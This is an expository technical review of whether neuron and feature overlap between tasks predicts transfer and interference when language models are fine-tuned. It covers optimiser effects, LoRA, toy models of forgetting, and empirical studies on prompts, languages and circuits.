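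*Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models* (2025) notes, though, that the hidden states of current models often contain many near-zero values. Swish gives about $-0.03$ at $u = -5$ and about 5 at $u = 5$, so for the same $v$ and $g$ the output-weight gradient is about 150 times smaller at $u = -5$. Quiet neurons therefore get small gradients rather than none, and the threshold for calling a neuron quiet is again a matter of choice.

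Even that weaker rule depends on the optimiser. Adam, the method behind most fine-tuning of language models, divides a running average of each weight's gradient by the square root of a running average of its square. On the first step this gives

$$\Delta\theta = -\eta\,\frac{\nabla L}{|\nabla L| + \epsilon},$$

with $\epsilon$ typically $10^{-8}$. A weight with a gradient of 0.0001 therefore moves almost exactly as far as a weight with a gradient of 0.1. A gradient that has always been zero still produces no movement, but Adam largely erases the difference between quiet and loud neurons as long as their gradients keep a steady sign. Gradients that often change sign partly cancel in the running average.

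Weight decay shrinks every weight by a fraction $\eta\lambda$ at each step, whether or not the neuron fires. With a step size $\eta$ of $10^{-5}$ and a decay strength $\lambda$ of 0.1, the weights of a neuron that never fires shrink by about 1% over 10,000 steps. That is usually too little to matter in a short fine-tuning run, but a test that counts any weight change at all would fail because it would include neurons that never fired.

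Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is a larger exception. It freezes the model's own matrices and trains a small correction to some of them. For an MLP's output matrix, which has one column per neuron, the corrected matrix is $W_2 + PQ$. (Papers on LoRA call the two factors $B$ and $A$, but here A and B are tasks.) $P$ has $r$ columns and $Q$ has $r$ rows, where the rank $r$ is a small number such as 16. By default, $P$ starts at zero and $Q$ at random values, so the correction is zero at first. If both started at zero, all the gradients would stay zero and the model would learn nothing, as *The Impact of Initialization on LoRA Finetuning Dynamics* (2024) explains.

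Let $G_j$ be the gradient that neuron $j$'s output weights would get in ordinary fine-tuning, and $q_j$ the column of $Q$ for that neuron. After one step of gradient descent, $P = -\eta \sum_j G_j\,q_j^\top$, and the output weights of neuron $i$ have changed by

$$\Delta w_{\text{out},i} = P q_i = -\eta \sum_j (q_j \cdot q_i)\, G_j.$$

If neuron $i$ is silent, $G_i$ is zero, but the other terms remain, so the neuron's update is a random mixture of the active neurons' updates. For example, with $r = 1$, one active neuron with $q_1 = 1$ and one silent neuron with $q_2 = 0.5$, the silent neuron's output weights move half as far as the active neuron's.

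At realistic ranks the mixing can be nearly complete. Suppose $r$ is 16 and 100 neurons are active, with gradients of equal size and unrelated directions. The terms from other neurons then dominate the sum, and a silent neuron's output weights move on average more than 90% as far as an active neuron's. This doesn't change the output on task A, where the neuron stays silent, but it does on any task that uses the neuron. Two tasks with no neurons in common can therefore affect each other through LoRA.

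LoRA leaves a silent ReLU neuron's input weights unchanged but changes its output weights. In a correction to the input matrix, each neuron has its own row of $P$, which starts at zero and gets no gradient while the neuron is silent. Starting $P$ at random values and $Q$ at zero would reverse this. *Asymmetry in Low-Rank Adapters of Foundation Models* (2024) tried that initialisation in a RoBERTa model, and the trend in how similar the learned matrices were across settings also reversed, so the starting values do affect the finished adapter. Many LoRA runs adapt only the attention matrices, so they change no neuron's own weights.

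### What a training step on one task does to another

A small gradient step on task A changes the weights by $-\eta\,\nabla L_A$. To a first approximation, task B's loss then changes by

$$\Delta L_B \approx -\eta\, \nabla L_A \cdot \nabla L_B.$$

This dot product is a sum over all the weights, so it splits into one part per neuron plus parts for the attention heads and everything else. Take a token $s$ from task A and a token $t$ from task B. For one ReLU layer, the neurons' part is

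$$-\eta \sum_i \Big[ a_{i,s}\,a_{i,t}\,(g_s \cdot g_t) \;+\; \mathbb{1}_{i,s}\,\mathbb{1}_{i,t}\,(w_i \cdot g_s)(w_i \cdot g_t)(h_s \cdot h_t + 1) \Big],$$

where $w_i$ is neuron $i$'s output weights and $\mathbb{1}_{i,s}$ is 1 if the neuron fires at token $s$. The total effect adds this up over all pairs of tokens. A neuron that fires on only one of the tasks contributes nothing, so at this level of approximation only shared neurons can carry an effect from one task to the other. This is the best theoretical argument for counting them.

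The formula also shows why the count is not enough. In the part that comes from the output weights, the factor $g_s \cdot g_t$ is the same for every neuron in the layer and can be taken out of the sum:

$$-\eta\,(g_s \cdot g_t) \sum_i a_{i,s}\,a_{i,t}.$$

The sum measures how much the two tokens' activations overlap. It cannot be negative for ReLU neurons, so whether training helps or harms task B depends on the sign of $g_s \cdot g_t$, which is positive if the two error signals agree and negative if they conflict. With an activation sum of 10 and a step size of 0.001, task B's loss falls by 0.002 if $g_s \cdot g_t$ is $0.2$ and rises by 0.002 if it is $-0.2$, even though the overlap is the same. In gated models, the activations can also have opposite signs, which can make the sum negative and reverse the effect.

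Robert French argued in 1991 that overlapping activations cause catastrophic forgetting, the severe loss of an old task when a network learns a new one, and proposed measuring the overlap. In *Does the Adam Optimizer Exacerbate Catastrophic Forgetting?*, Ashley, Ghiassian and Sutton (2021) updated his measure to the average product of two inputs' activations, which is the activation sum above divided by the number of neurons. They trained small networks on one pair of handwritten digits, then on another pair, with four optimisers. Networks trained with RMSProp, a relative of Adam, had the second-highest activation overlap but kept by far the most accuracy on the first pair. Ashley and colleagues conclude that overlap alone cannot explain forgetting, as one would expect if the factor that multiplies the activation sum also varies.

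*Sequential Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting in Differentiable Resistor Networks*, a 2026 paper on trainable electrical circuits, varies that other factor on its own by keeping the inputs fixed and gradually changing the second task's targets from identical to the first task's to opposite. The two tasks' gradients pointed the same way when the targets were identical, and the network forgot nothing; when the targets were opposite, the gradients pointed in opposite directions and forgetting was at its worst. Because the inputs were the same, both tasks produced the same activations before training on the second one began, so an overlap score based on those activations would have been at its maximum throughout.

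A more general formula separates the same ingredients for language models. Ren and Sutherland worked it out in 2024, and *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) applies it to models that refuse harmless requests. If the model trains on input $x$ with answer $y$, its log-probabilities on another input $x'$ change by

$$\Delta \log \pi(\cdot \mid x') = -\eta\,\mathcal{A}(x')\,\mathcal{K}(x', x)\,\mathcal{G}(x, y) + O(\eta^2).$$

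$\mathcal{G}$ is the error on the training example, $\mathcal{K}$ compares how the two inputs' scores depend on the weights, and $\mathcal{A}$ turns changes in scores into changes in log-probability. Shared neurons affect $\mathcal{K}$. Comparing the two inputs' activations cannot reveal $\mathcal{G}$, because it depends on the target answer.

The approximation holds for small steps, and fine-tuning takes thousands of them. It also fails in the common case where the model already does task B perfectly. $\nabla L_B$ is then zero, so the formula predicts no effect, although any large enough change to the shared weights will do damage. Adam complicates the formula further by rescaling every term. The formula is therefore more useful for showing what an overlap score leaves out than for predicting the result of a full training run. *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance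 in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, by Li, Sen and colleagues (2026), reports damage between tasks of different kinds whose important components overlapped heavily, so the sign missing from overlap scores is a problem in real models too.

### One neuron, two unrelated features

A much simplified version of Bricken and colleagues' polysemantic neuron shows how training on one task can affect an unrelated one. The neuron has two input features, with values $h = (1,\ 0)$ on Korean text and $h = (0,\ 1)$ on an HTTP request. Its input weights are $(1,\ 1)$, and it has no bias. Its activation, multiplied by a single output weight of 1, adds to a score that both tasks use. The activation and the score are therefore both 1 on either input.

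If this is the only neuron, the Jaccard index for the two tasks is 1, while the overlap in features is 0. Suppose we train on Korean translation with a target score of 1.5 and the loss $\tfrac12(\text{score} - \text{target})^2$. The error is $-0.5$. With a step size of 0.1, the first step raises both the output weight and the Korean input weight to 1.05. The HTTP input weight stays at 1 because the HTTP feature was absent. But both tasks use the output weight, so the score on HTTP requests also rises to 1.05.

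When training is complete, the Korean input weight and the output weight have both reached $\sqrt{1.5}$, or about 1.22, and their product is the required 1.5. The score on HTTP requests is now 1.22, although no HTTP request appeared in training. What this does to web-server debugging depends on the score that debugging needs:

| Score needed for debugging | Debugging loss before | Debugging loss after |
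|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.263 |
| 1.0 | 0 | 0.025 |
| 1.5 | 0.125 | 0.038 |

With the same neuron, overlap and training run, the loss on the second task can more than double, rise slightly from zero, or fall most of the way to zero by luck. In the first row, the first-order formula predicts that the loss will rise by 0.025 after one step, and it actually rises by 0.026. In the middle row, the formula predicts no change on the first step, because debugging starts with no error.

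A real model would spread both features over many neurons, and later layers could tell Korean from HTTP by the pattern across those neurons. The other neurons might compensate for some of the change. Still, *Signal in the Noise* (2025) argues that features with unrelated meanings can interfere in language models because they share neurons, and that a few "hub" neurons store more features than the rest. These hubs would appear in the neuron sets of many tasks and raise the overlap between many unrelated pairs. An SAE that separated the two features would correctly show that the tasks share no features, but it would not show that both depend on the same output weight.

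Awasthi, Gupta and colleagues, in *Local Edits, Global Spillover*, use the term "fine-tuning spillover" for unexpected changes in unrelated behaviour after training on a few examples. Polysemantic neurons are one way this could happen. If so, counting the neurons two tasks share could help estimate how much training on one might affect the other, even where the count is wrong as a measure of how related the tasks are.

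### Related tasks on different neurons

Neuron overlap can also understate how related two tasks are. Suppose one neuron fires on complaints about films and another on complaints about food, and both raise the score of "negative" in the same way. The two review tasks then do the same thing with different neurons, so their overlap is zero. Training on restaurant reviews does not change the film neuron, but it may still affect how the model classifies film reviews through other weights. For example, if training makes a later layer respond more strongly to the "negative" direction, it affects both tasks.

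A threshold can create the same appearance in neurons that both tasks do use. Suppose two redundant neurons have these activations:

| | Film reviews | Restaurant reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| Neuron 2 | 0.9 | 1.0 |

A researcher who keeps only the top neuron for each task finds no overlap. Yet the activation sum that determines the size of the output-weight effect is $1.0 \times 0.9 + 0.9 \times 1.0 = 1.8$, compared with 1.81 when film reviews are paired with themselves. Training on one task would therefore affect the other almost as strongly as if they were the same task. A continuous score, such as the cosine of the activations, would show this redundancy much more clearly than a list of top neurons.

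### A model of forgetting based on features

If neurons can mislead in both directions, an obvious alternative is to work with features. Masip, van de Ven and colleagues (2026), in *Putting a Face to Forgetting*, do this in a toy model where they know the features in advance. Each feature $i$ has an activation $f_i(x)$ on input $x$ and a vector $\phi_i$ in a space with fewer dimensions than there are features. A readout vector $w$, which they call a probe, turns the combined activation into a prediction:

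$$\hat{y}(x) = w^\top \sum_i f_i(x)\,\phi_i.$$

The model learns task A with one probe and then task B with a new one, while the feature vectors serve both. Under task B, the average update to a feature vector is

$$\Delta\phi_i = -\eta\,\Big(\sum_j \gamma_j\,\Sigma_{ij} - \beta_i\Big)\,w.$$

Here $\beta_i$ is the average of $y f_i$, which measures what feature $i$ should contribute to task B's answer. $\gamma_j = w \cdot \phi_j$ is how strongly the probe relies on feature $j$, and $\Sigma_{ij}$ is the average of $f_i f_j$, which is large if the two features are often active together. The bracket equals the average of $(\hat{y} - y)\,f_i$, which is error times activation, as in the neuron gradient but with features in place of neurons.

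If feature $i$ is never active in task B, the bracket is zero and the feature vector does not change, which is the best case for task A. The worst case in the theory is a feature that is active in both tasks but should push their answers in opposite directions. The paper also identifies a risk when a feature is active in task B but irrelevant to its answer, so that $\beta_i$ is about zero. Training on task B then puts no pressure on the model to keep that feature distinct from the others.

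The damage can take two forms. A feature can become harder to distinguish because its vector shrinks or turns towards other features' vectors. The paper measures this with the feature's allocated capacity,

$$C_i = \frac{(\phi_i \cdot \phi_i)^2}{\sum_j (\phi_i \cdot \phi_j)^2},$$

which is 1 for a feature at right angles to all others. With two features of length 1 and a cosine of 0.5 between them, each has a capacity of 0.8. Alternatively, the feature can remain perfectly distinct while its vector moves, so that task A's old probe misreads it. A new probe would repair that kind of forgetting, but no probe can fully undo a loss of capacity.

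Masip and colleagues use this to explain why networks often forget a task most after learning one of intermediate similarity, a pattern that earlier studies had found. Performance on the old task, plotted against similarity, forms a U. In their account, very different tasks activate separate features, and very similar tasks use the same features in the same way. Tasks of intermediate similarity share features but need them for different things.

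*Maslow's Hammer for Catastrophic Forgetting* (Lee, Sarao Mannelli and colleagues, 2022) had already offered an explanation in terms of neurons. It describes a network with two hidden neurons trained on two tasks in turn, each of which needed only one neuron. After the first task, one neuron had specialised and the other was nearly idle. If the second task was the same as the first, the network kept using the specialised neuron. If it was unrelated, training mostly changed the idle one. If it was partly related, training changed both, which made the specialised neuron less suited to the first task. Both tasks drew their inputs from the same distribution, so before the second round of training each neuron fired equally on both. Activation overlap measured at that point could not have distinguished the harmless pairs of tasks from the harmful ones, because the differences in which neuron was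 used for the second task arose only during that training.

To test their account, Masip and colleagues used Adam to train a model with 80 features in 20 dimensions on five tasks in a row. The model forgot almost nothing when the tasks activated separate features. It forgot much more when all features were active in every task but each task needed only its own features. Using more probes per task increased forgetting further, because more feature vectors had to overlap with at least one probe.

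A larger experiment varied two things separately: how many features the tasks shared, and how well the shared features' contributions agreed. With no shared features, forgetting was near zero at every level of agreement. With all features shared, the model lost the following share of its original performance on earlier tasks:

| Contributions of the shared features | Performance lost |
|---|---|
| opposed | 33% |
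| unrelated | 36% |
| identical | 21% |

All three rows have the same feature overlap, so counting shared features could not have predicted the difference between them. This is the sign problem again, and it remained even though the true features were known. Changing only the number of shared features also doesn't produce the U. With unrelated contributions, the loss rises steadily from near zero to 26% at half overlap and 36% at full overlap. The U appears only if "similarity" runs from separate features, through shared features with different roles, to shared features with the same role.

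The results support the theory's best case more clearly than its worst case. According to the main argument, opposed contributions should have been the most harmful, but unrelated ones did slightly more damage, which fits the remark about irrelevant features better. The gap between 33% and 36% is small for an average over five runs. In the resistor networks, forgetting grew all the way from identical to opposite targets. Whether forgetting peaks at intermediate similarity seems to depend on whether "dissimilar" means that a task makes opposite demands on the same inputs or that it uses other features altogether.

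The 21% loss with identical contributions is more surprising, since the second task only reinforces what the first one needed. The paper traces the loss to feature vectors that grew longer, which made the old probes respond too strongly. New probes recovered nearly all of the lost performance. At half overlap with unrelated contributions, new probes cut the loss from 26% to 12%. Much of the forgetting in this model therefore occurs because the old probes misread features that are still there, which matters for predicting transfer from the features alone.

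The protection that separate features provide also depends on the assumption that training adjusts each feature vector directly. In a real network, the same weights help to compute many features, so changing them for one feature can disturb another. When Masip and colleagues added layers to their toy model, it showed some forgetting even when tasks had separate features.

Wasilewski, Woźniak and colleagues (2026), in *Sparsity, Superposition, and Forgetting*, studied a network of that kind. Their tasks also used separate features, but the network had to compute them from mixed signals and store them in too few dimensions. Training on each new task also included some old examples. Weakly represented features that overlapped heavily with others lost the most strength, while strongly represented features stayed strong despite the overlap. Strength here means the length of a feature's vector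 rather than accuracy on a task, so the link to forgetting is indirect. Still, the result suggests that two equally overlapping features can differ greatly in how vulnerable they are.

Masip and colleagues also studied a small vision transformer that learned to classify ten kinds of object, two at a time. They tracked its features with a crosscoder, a variant of the SAE that uses one list of features for several versions of a model. The features that mattered most for each pair stayed active through all five rounds of training, but their contributions changed and accuracy on the earlier pairs fell. This looks like the harmful case in the theory. But when they rebuilt the old readouts from the changed feature vectors, accuracy recovered only for the first pair, dogs and trucks. The second pair, cats and cars, had largely shared that pair's features. For the other pairs, the main problem seemed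 to be that the vectors had shrunk.

When the network had to choose among all the classes seen so far instead of between two, features crowding together became the larger problem. The paper calls these results preliminary. Its crosscoder had only 192 features for a 128-dimensional space, so some features may have combined several things that the network represented separately, and such features tend to look active in every task.

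## Studies that correlate neuron overlap with transfer

If training on one task affects another, to first order, only through the neurons they share, then tasks that share more neurons should on average affect each other more. Since 2021, researchers have looked for this pattern by correlating overlap with transfer across many pairs of tasks or languages. Most of them studied forms of transfer that leave the model's weights unchanged, so their results are only indirect evidence about fine-tuning.

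### Soft prompts that activate the same neurons

In *On Transferability of Prompt Tuning for Natural Language Processing*, Su, Wang and colleagues (2021) trained soft prompts for 17 tasks. A soft prompt is a series of vectors, here 100, placed before the input like extra words. Training changes only these vectors, not the model. The tasks were of six types: sentiment analysis, natural language inference (deciding whether one sentence follows from another), ethical judgement, paraphrase detection, question answering and summarisation. The researchers tested several sizes of T5, which generates text, and of RoBERTa, which fills in blanks. They used RoBERTa only for the 13 classification tasks because it could not produce answers of varying length.

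To measure transfer, the researchers reused each prompt on the other tasks without further training. Prompts generally worked well on tasks of the same type, and sometimes outperformed the prompt trained for that task. On tasks of a different type, they often did no better than random vectors.

To measure overlap, they ran the model on each prompt alone, without the review or question that would normally follow it. They listed every neuron with an activation above zero at the position where the model produces its answer. The overlap of two prompts is the set cosine from earlier, $|A \cap B| / \sqrt{|A|\,|B|}$, where $A$ and $B$ are the two lists.

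Su and colleagues counted only the neurons in the top three layers, where activity depended most on the task. In the 11-billion-parameter T5, prompts for different tasks of the same type had an average overlap of 0.53 in those layers, compared with 0.46 for tasks of different types. In the bottom three layers the averages were 0.75 and 0.76, so overlap there did not distinguish related tasks from unrelated ones.

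For each target task, they ranked the source prompts by neuron overlap and by how well they transferred, then computed Spearman's rank correlation between the two rankings (1 means the same order, 0 no relation). The average was 0.497 in RoBERTa-large, which has 330 million parameters, and 0.369 in the 11-billion-parameter T5. The best measure that compared the prompt vectors directly scored slightly lower, at 0.447 and 0.335.

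Within the T5 family, the correlation fell from 0.525 in the smallest model to 0.491 in the next and 0.369 in the largest. Su and colleagues suspect this is because a large model has many neurons that can do the same job, so two prompts can get the same result by activating different ones. When they trained three prompts per task from different random starting points and kept only the neurons that all three activated, the correlation in the largest T5 rose to 0.463.

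That result fits the redundancy explanation, but the same step would also help if individual prompts were noisy. In RoBERTa-large, two prompts for the same task had an overlap of only 0.394, compared with 0.214 for prompts from different tasks. Much of each prompt's list therefore depended on the training run rather than the task.

### What task type alone would predict

A correlation of about 0.5 is hard to judge without knowing what a much cruder score would achieve. Suppose a score reflects only whether two tasks are of the same type. It ranks sources of the target's type first and is otherwise random. If sources of the same type also always transfer best, the expected rank correlation for a target with $n$ possible sources, $k$ of them of its own type, is

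$$\frac{3k(n-k)}{n^2-1}.$$

With 13 tasks, each target has 12 possible sources. The table compares the formula with the correlations that Su and colleagues report for RoBERTa-large.

| Type of target task | Tasks | Neuron overlap | Type alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment analysis | 6 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Natural language inference | 3 | 0.46 | 0.42 |
| Ethical judgement | 2 | 0.14 | 0.23 |
| Paraphrase detection | 2 | 0.29 | 0.23 |
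| All | 13 | 0.50 | 0.51 |

The two columns are close. The formula somewhat overestimates how well the crude score does, because sources of the same type do not always transfer best. Even so, the average correlation is weak evidence that neuron overlap measures anything beyond task type. To be useful in practice, overlap would have to identify which of several sentiment tasks is the best source for a new sentiment task, since a sentiment task is obviously a better source for it than a paraphrase task.

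The mix of tasks also affects comparisons between models. For the 17 tasks in T5, the formula gives only 0.37, because most of the added tasks have only one other task of the same type. The task mix can therefore explain why the correlation is lower in T5 than in RoBERTa-large, without any effect of model size. The decline within the T5 family is better evidence of a size effect, since the tasks stayed the same.

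Tasks of the same type also had nearly the same answer words. Sentiment tasks used "positive" and "negative", while paraphrase tasks used "true" and "false", so overlap at the position where the model produces the answer could partly reflect those words. When Su and colleagues replaced all the answer words with numbers in a smaller RoBERTa, prompts still generally failed to transfer between types. Different answer words are therefore not the main reason for the failures, but this test does not show how much the words contribute to the overlap.

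The way a task is presented can substantially change the circuit found for it. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) compares circuits for variants of the same task that differ in complexity, syntax or subject matter. When each circuit consisted of the top 5% of edges, the average Jaccard index between variants ranged from 0.30 to 0.66, depending on the task and model. Two different tasks in the same format may therefore have more similar circuits than two versions of one task.

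### Skill neurons

Wang, Wen and colleagues (2022), in *Finding Skill Neurons in Pre-trained Transformer-based Language Models*, tried to improve the overlap score by discarding neurons that have little to do with the task. They call the rest "skill neurons" and find them by testing how well each neuron alone predicts the right answer.

Suppose a neuron's average activation at one soft-prompt token is 0.4 over the training reviews. The method treats any activation above 0.4 as a vote for "positive" and anything below as a vote for "negative". If these votes are right for 90% of the reviews in a separate set, the neuron scores 0.9. If they are right for only 10%, it also scores 0.9, because a low activation is then a reliable sign of a positive review. In symbols, with $\mathrm{Acc}$ the share of correct votes,

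$$\mathrm{Pred} = \max(\mathrm{Acc},\ 1 - \mathrm{Acc}).$$

The researchers first split tasks with more than two answers into yes-or-no questions. For each neuron, they then took the score at its best prompt token and averaged it over five separately trained prompts.

In RoBERTa-base, the best single neuron classified sentences from film reviews with 91.6% accuracy, while the whole model with a trained prompt reached 91.8%. With random prompts, the best neuron reached 78.1%, compared with 52.8% in a network with random weights. Most of this ability therefore seems to come from pretraining, which matters for any method that forecasts from the base model.

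A neuron's activation can predict the answer without affecting it, so Wang, Wen and colleagues also added random noise to the neurons' activations. Accuracy at classifying the sentiment of tweets fell much faster when they started with the top neurons for tweets or film reviews than when they chose neurons at random. The choice of answer words had little effect on the neurons' rankings, which still had an average correlation of 0.87 when the researchers used random words as labels. This is a more direct check on answer words than the one in the 2021 study.

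They then recomputed the overlap of activated neurons for seven classification tasks, using only the top 20% of each target task's skill neurons. The average correlation with prompt transfer rose from 0.53 to 0.71. Filtering clearly helped, but comparing the result with task type again makes it less impressive. These seven tasks fall into three types, and the formula above gives an expected correlation of 0.54 for the crude task-type score when it orders sources within each group at random. If the score leaves those sources tied instead, its expected correlation is 0.73. Each target also has only six source tasks, so a couple of swaps in a ranking can change the result noticeably.

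Some filter seems necessary, because many neurons are active on every task. According to *SelectInfer* (2026), question answering, summarisation and translation share 68 to 72% of their 40% most active neurons in Llama 3.2 3B, where random lists would share 40%. *Neuron Level Analysis of Large Language Model in Legal Domain Reasoning* (2026) removes the neurons that matter for all seven of its tasks, rather than looking for predictive ones, and finds task-specific sets among the rest.

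Filtering neurons too strictly can hide overlap between tasks. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026) describes sparse probes, small classifiers that detect a model's false answers from the activations of a few neurons. In Gemma 3 4B, the probes for biomedical questions and for one set of general-knowledge questions had no neurons in common, but each worked to some extent on the other's questions. The method favours very short lists of neurons, which can leave out redundant ones that serve both datasets, so zero overlap is poor evidence that nothing transfers between two tasks.

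Neither prompt-tuning study can show which weights fine-tuning would change, because prompt tuning changes none of them. The studies also can't show interference, such as a model forgetting French after training on restaurant reviews, because removing a soft prompt restores the base model exactly.

### Languages that share neurons

A model fine-tuned on a task in English often gets better at the same task in other languages. This makes language pairs a useful test case, because the task and answer format can stay fixed while the neuron overlap varies.

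*Same Neurons, Different Languages* (2022) examines where three multilingual models encode grammatical properties in 43 languages. The models mostly used the same neurons for languages from the same branch of a family or with similar grammar. Overlap was also higher for languages with more pretraining text and lower in larger models. The paper only speculates that more overlap would improve transfer.

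Wang, Minervini and Ponti (2024), in *Probing the Emergence of Cross-lingual Alignment during LLM Training*, used fine-tuning to test the link between neuron overlap and transfer across languages. They studied three BLOOM models, with 560 million to 1.7 billion weights, using copies saved at various points during pretraining. For each copy and language, they identified the 50 units that carried the most information about a grammatical property such as number or gender. They then fine-tuned each copy on English data only, using a form of LoRA, and tested it in other languages. Overlap for individual language pairs correlated with performance at 0.57 to 0.72 for natural language inference and 0.53 to 0.64 for labelling parts of speech.

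The "neurons" here are dimensions of the model's hidden state, which have no input and output weights of their own, so the result cannot support the modification claim. The model's general ability may also affect both overlap and transfer. One checkpoint of each of the two smaller models had almost no overlap between languages and performed poorly even in English. If a checkpoint is a bad model overall, both overlap and transfer will be low. The largest model had no such collapse, and its correlations for individual pairs were still 0.57 and 0.53. But its overlap rose steadily during pretraining, as general ability usually does, so general ability could explain these correlations too.

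Other researchers tried to use neurons to improve transfer instead of only predicting it. Mondal, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *Language-specific Neurons Do Not Facilitate Cross-Lingual Transfer*, concentrated on neurons that are active mainly in one language. One of their selection methods computes the share $P_l$ of a neuron's activity that falls on each language $l$ and then the entropy

$$-\sum_l P_l \log P_l,$$

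which is low if a few languages account for most of the activity. After fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on English natural language inference, they tested it in other languages while setting that language's neurons to their average activation for the language. Accuracy went from 75.0% to 75.2% in Hindi and from 70.0% to 70.4% in Urdu, but from 80.5% to 79.5% in Vietnamese. Training these neurons specifically did not help either.

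The choice of neurons also depended on the selection method. A second method, based on how often activations are unusually high, produced largely different lists. On Chinese question answering, setting the neurons to their averages cut exact answers from 56% to 10% with the first list and raised them to 61% with the second. The study changed neurons that languages mostly do not share, so it does not test overlap directly. It does show that changing a neuron associated with a language does not necessarily improve transfer to that language.

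In *Linguistic Neuron Overlap Patterns to Facilitate Cross-lingual Transfer on Low-resource Languages*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2025) started from that negative result and asked whether shared neurons would do better. Their task was translating single words between languages such as Arabic and Hebrew. Llama 3 8B got 47.0% of these right when asked directly and 64.5% when told to go through English. Xu and colleagues chose the best intermediate language for each pair by measuring the statistical dependence between the neurons that the source and target languages share and the neurons specific to each candidate.

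They also tried simpler rules, including always using English and choosing the candidate with the highest average Jaccard index to the source and target. The table averages their results over the 12 pairs that do not include English.

| Rule for choosing the language | Gain in Llama 3 8B (points) | Gain in Mistral 7B (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Always English | 8.9 | 5.0 |
| Highest Jaccard index | 8.4 | 2.4 |
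| Method of Xu and colleagues | 9.8 | 4.1 |

Choosing the intermediate language by plain neuron overlap gave worse results than always using English in both models. The more elaborate method scored about one point higher than English in Llama, where it chose English for nine of the 12 pairs, and about one point lower in Mistral. Going through another language helps, but neuron overlap did little to improve the choice of language. This experiment also did not change any weights.

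The evidence that related languages share more neurons is better, though it has exceptions. Tezuka and Inoue (2025), in *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis*, studied neurons in Llama 3 8B that move the model's internal vectors from a language-specific region towards one shared across languages. ("Transfer" in the title means this movement, not the effects of training.) For the top 1,000 such neurons, the Jaccard index was 0.75 for Dutch and Italian, 0.51 for Japanese and Korean, and 0.39 for Japanese and Dutch.

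In the same model, however, Xu and colleagues found English closer to Chinese (similarity score 0.505) than to German (0.469), and Arabic slightly closer to French than to Hebrew. They attribute such results to the mix of languages in the training data. These scores may still be useful for understanding the model, but they don't measure relatedness as a linguist would understand it.

### Overlap within and between domains of reasoning

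In August 2026, Han and colleagues reported greater neuron overlap within domains than across them in all six models they tested. At their main threshold, the top 0.1%, each task's list had 1,311 to 2,523 neurons, depending on the model. The average Jaccard index for each model ranged from 11.1 to 14.2% within domains and from 2.3 to 3.5% across them. The gap was at least 0.68 standard deviations in every model, and the test with shuffled domain labels gave p < 0.0001 for each.

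That test cannot rule out shared wording or format as the cause, so grouping the tasks by overlap alone is more informative. Automatic clustering by overlap nearly recovered the four domains, with an adjusted Rand index of 0.78, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Grouping by the similarity of the prompts' sentences reached only 0.39. The pattern of overlap was also similar across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.70. This is much stronger evidence that overlap tracks relatedness than the prompt-tuning studies provide.

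The researchers took the top neurons for one task, replaced their activations during a second task with the values from that task's paired prompt, and recorded how much accuracy fell. They did not measure transfer. The table gives the average overlap in percent and the average drop in accuracy in percentage points.

| Domain of the first task | Overlap within domain | Overlap with other domains | Accuracy lost within domain | Accuracy lost in other domains |
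|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal reasoning | 14.2 | 3.1 | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Language | 9.9 | 1.0 | 20.4 | 0.5 |
| Physical reasoning | 12.7 | 4.7 | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 8.6 | 3.0 | 7.9 | 2.0 |

Neurons chosen for one task also contribute to other tasks in the same domain, although the difference for social reasoning was not statistically significant. The size of the effect did not closely match the amount of overlap. Physical reasoning tasks shared more neurons with each other than language tasks did, but lost less accuracy.

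The losses are also large partly because activations from the paired prompt push the model towards a specific wrong answer. When Han and colleagues used mean-ablation instead in one of the models, Qwen2.5-32B, the loss fell from 32.9 to 8.0 points within formal reasoning and from 14.9 to 1.8 within physical reasoning. Losses within a domain were still larger than losses across domains.

Han and colleagues suggest that separate neurons may let a model learn in one domain without overwriting what it can do in another, but they did not train any of the models to check this. Arithmetic training could leave the top neurons for social reasoning unchanged and still affect social reasoning through attention heads, or through the many weaker neurons that a 0.1% threshold leaves out.

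## Ablation tests of whether shared heads and circuits do shared work

An attention head can appear on two tasks' lists and still do something different for each, which counting shared heads cannot rule out. Interventions can, because if a head does the same job in both tasks, changing its behaviour should have the same kind of effect on both.

### Two tasks that use the same heads

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, tested this in GPT-2 Medium on two tasks that differ in wording and grammar but both require the model to pick one of several earlier words and copy it. In indirect object identification (IOI), the model reads "Anna and Tom went to the museum. Tom handed a ticket to" and should continue with "Anna". In the coloured-objects task, it reads that there is a green cup, a red ball and a black pen on a table,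 and has to give the colour of the cup. GPT-2 Medium preferred the right name every time on IOI. On coloured objects it always answered with one of the three listed colours, but chose the right one only 49.6% of the time.

Merullo and colleagues found each circuit with path patching, a form of activation patching that isolates direct effects. They replaced one head's output with its value on a paired prompt and let the change reach only a chosen destination, such as the final output or the queries of certain later heads. They first looked for heads that directly affect the output, then for heads that affect those heads, and so on backwards. They let MLP outputs change in response to each patch but did not count MLP blocks as part of either circuit.

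| Heads | Names (IOI) | Coloured objects |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate-token and induction heads | detect the second "Tom" | detect the second "cup" |
| Inhibition heads | steer the mover heads away from "Tom" | active, but no help |
| Content-gatherer heads | no important role | steer the mover heads towards the cup's colour |
| Mover heads | copy "Anna" to the output | copy "green" to the output |
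| Negative mover head | lowers the score of "Tom" | nearly idle |

In both tasks, a repeated word determines what the mover heads copy. In IOI the repetition marks the name to avoid, and in the coloured-objects task it marks the object whose colour the model should give.

When Merullo and colleagues kept the top 2% of heads at each stage, the two circuits contained 32 different heads in total, and 25 of them were in both, so the 78% overlap is a Jaccard index. GPT-2 Medium has 384 heads, and two random sets of heads of the same sizes would share about two. The exact overlap depends on the 2% threshold, which they chose because it was the strictest that kept all the heads they had already identified in both circuits.

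They also worked out circuits for two comparison tasks: completing a date range with a later year, and naming a country's capital. The coloured-objects circuit includes 22% of the date circuit and 25% of the capitals circuit. But half of the parts in these two circuits are MLP blocks, which the main comparison left out. Counting only heads, the coloured-objects circuit includes four of the nine in the date circuit, four of the seven in the capitals circuit and 25 of the 29 in the IOI circuit. The overlap with the IOI circuit is still the largest, but the gap is smaller than the published percentages suggest.

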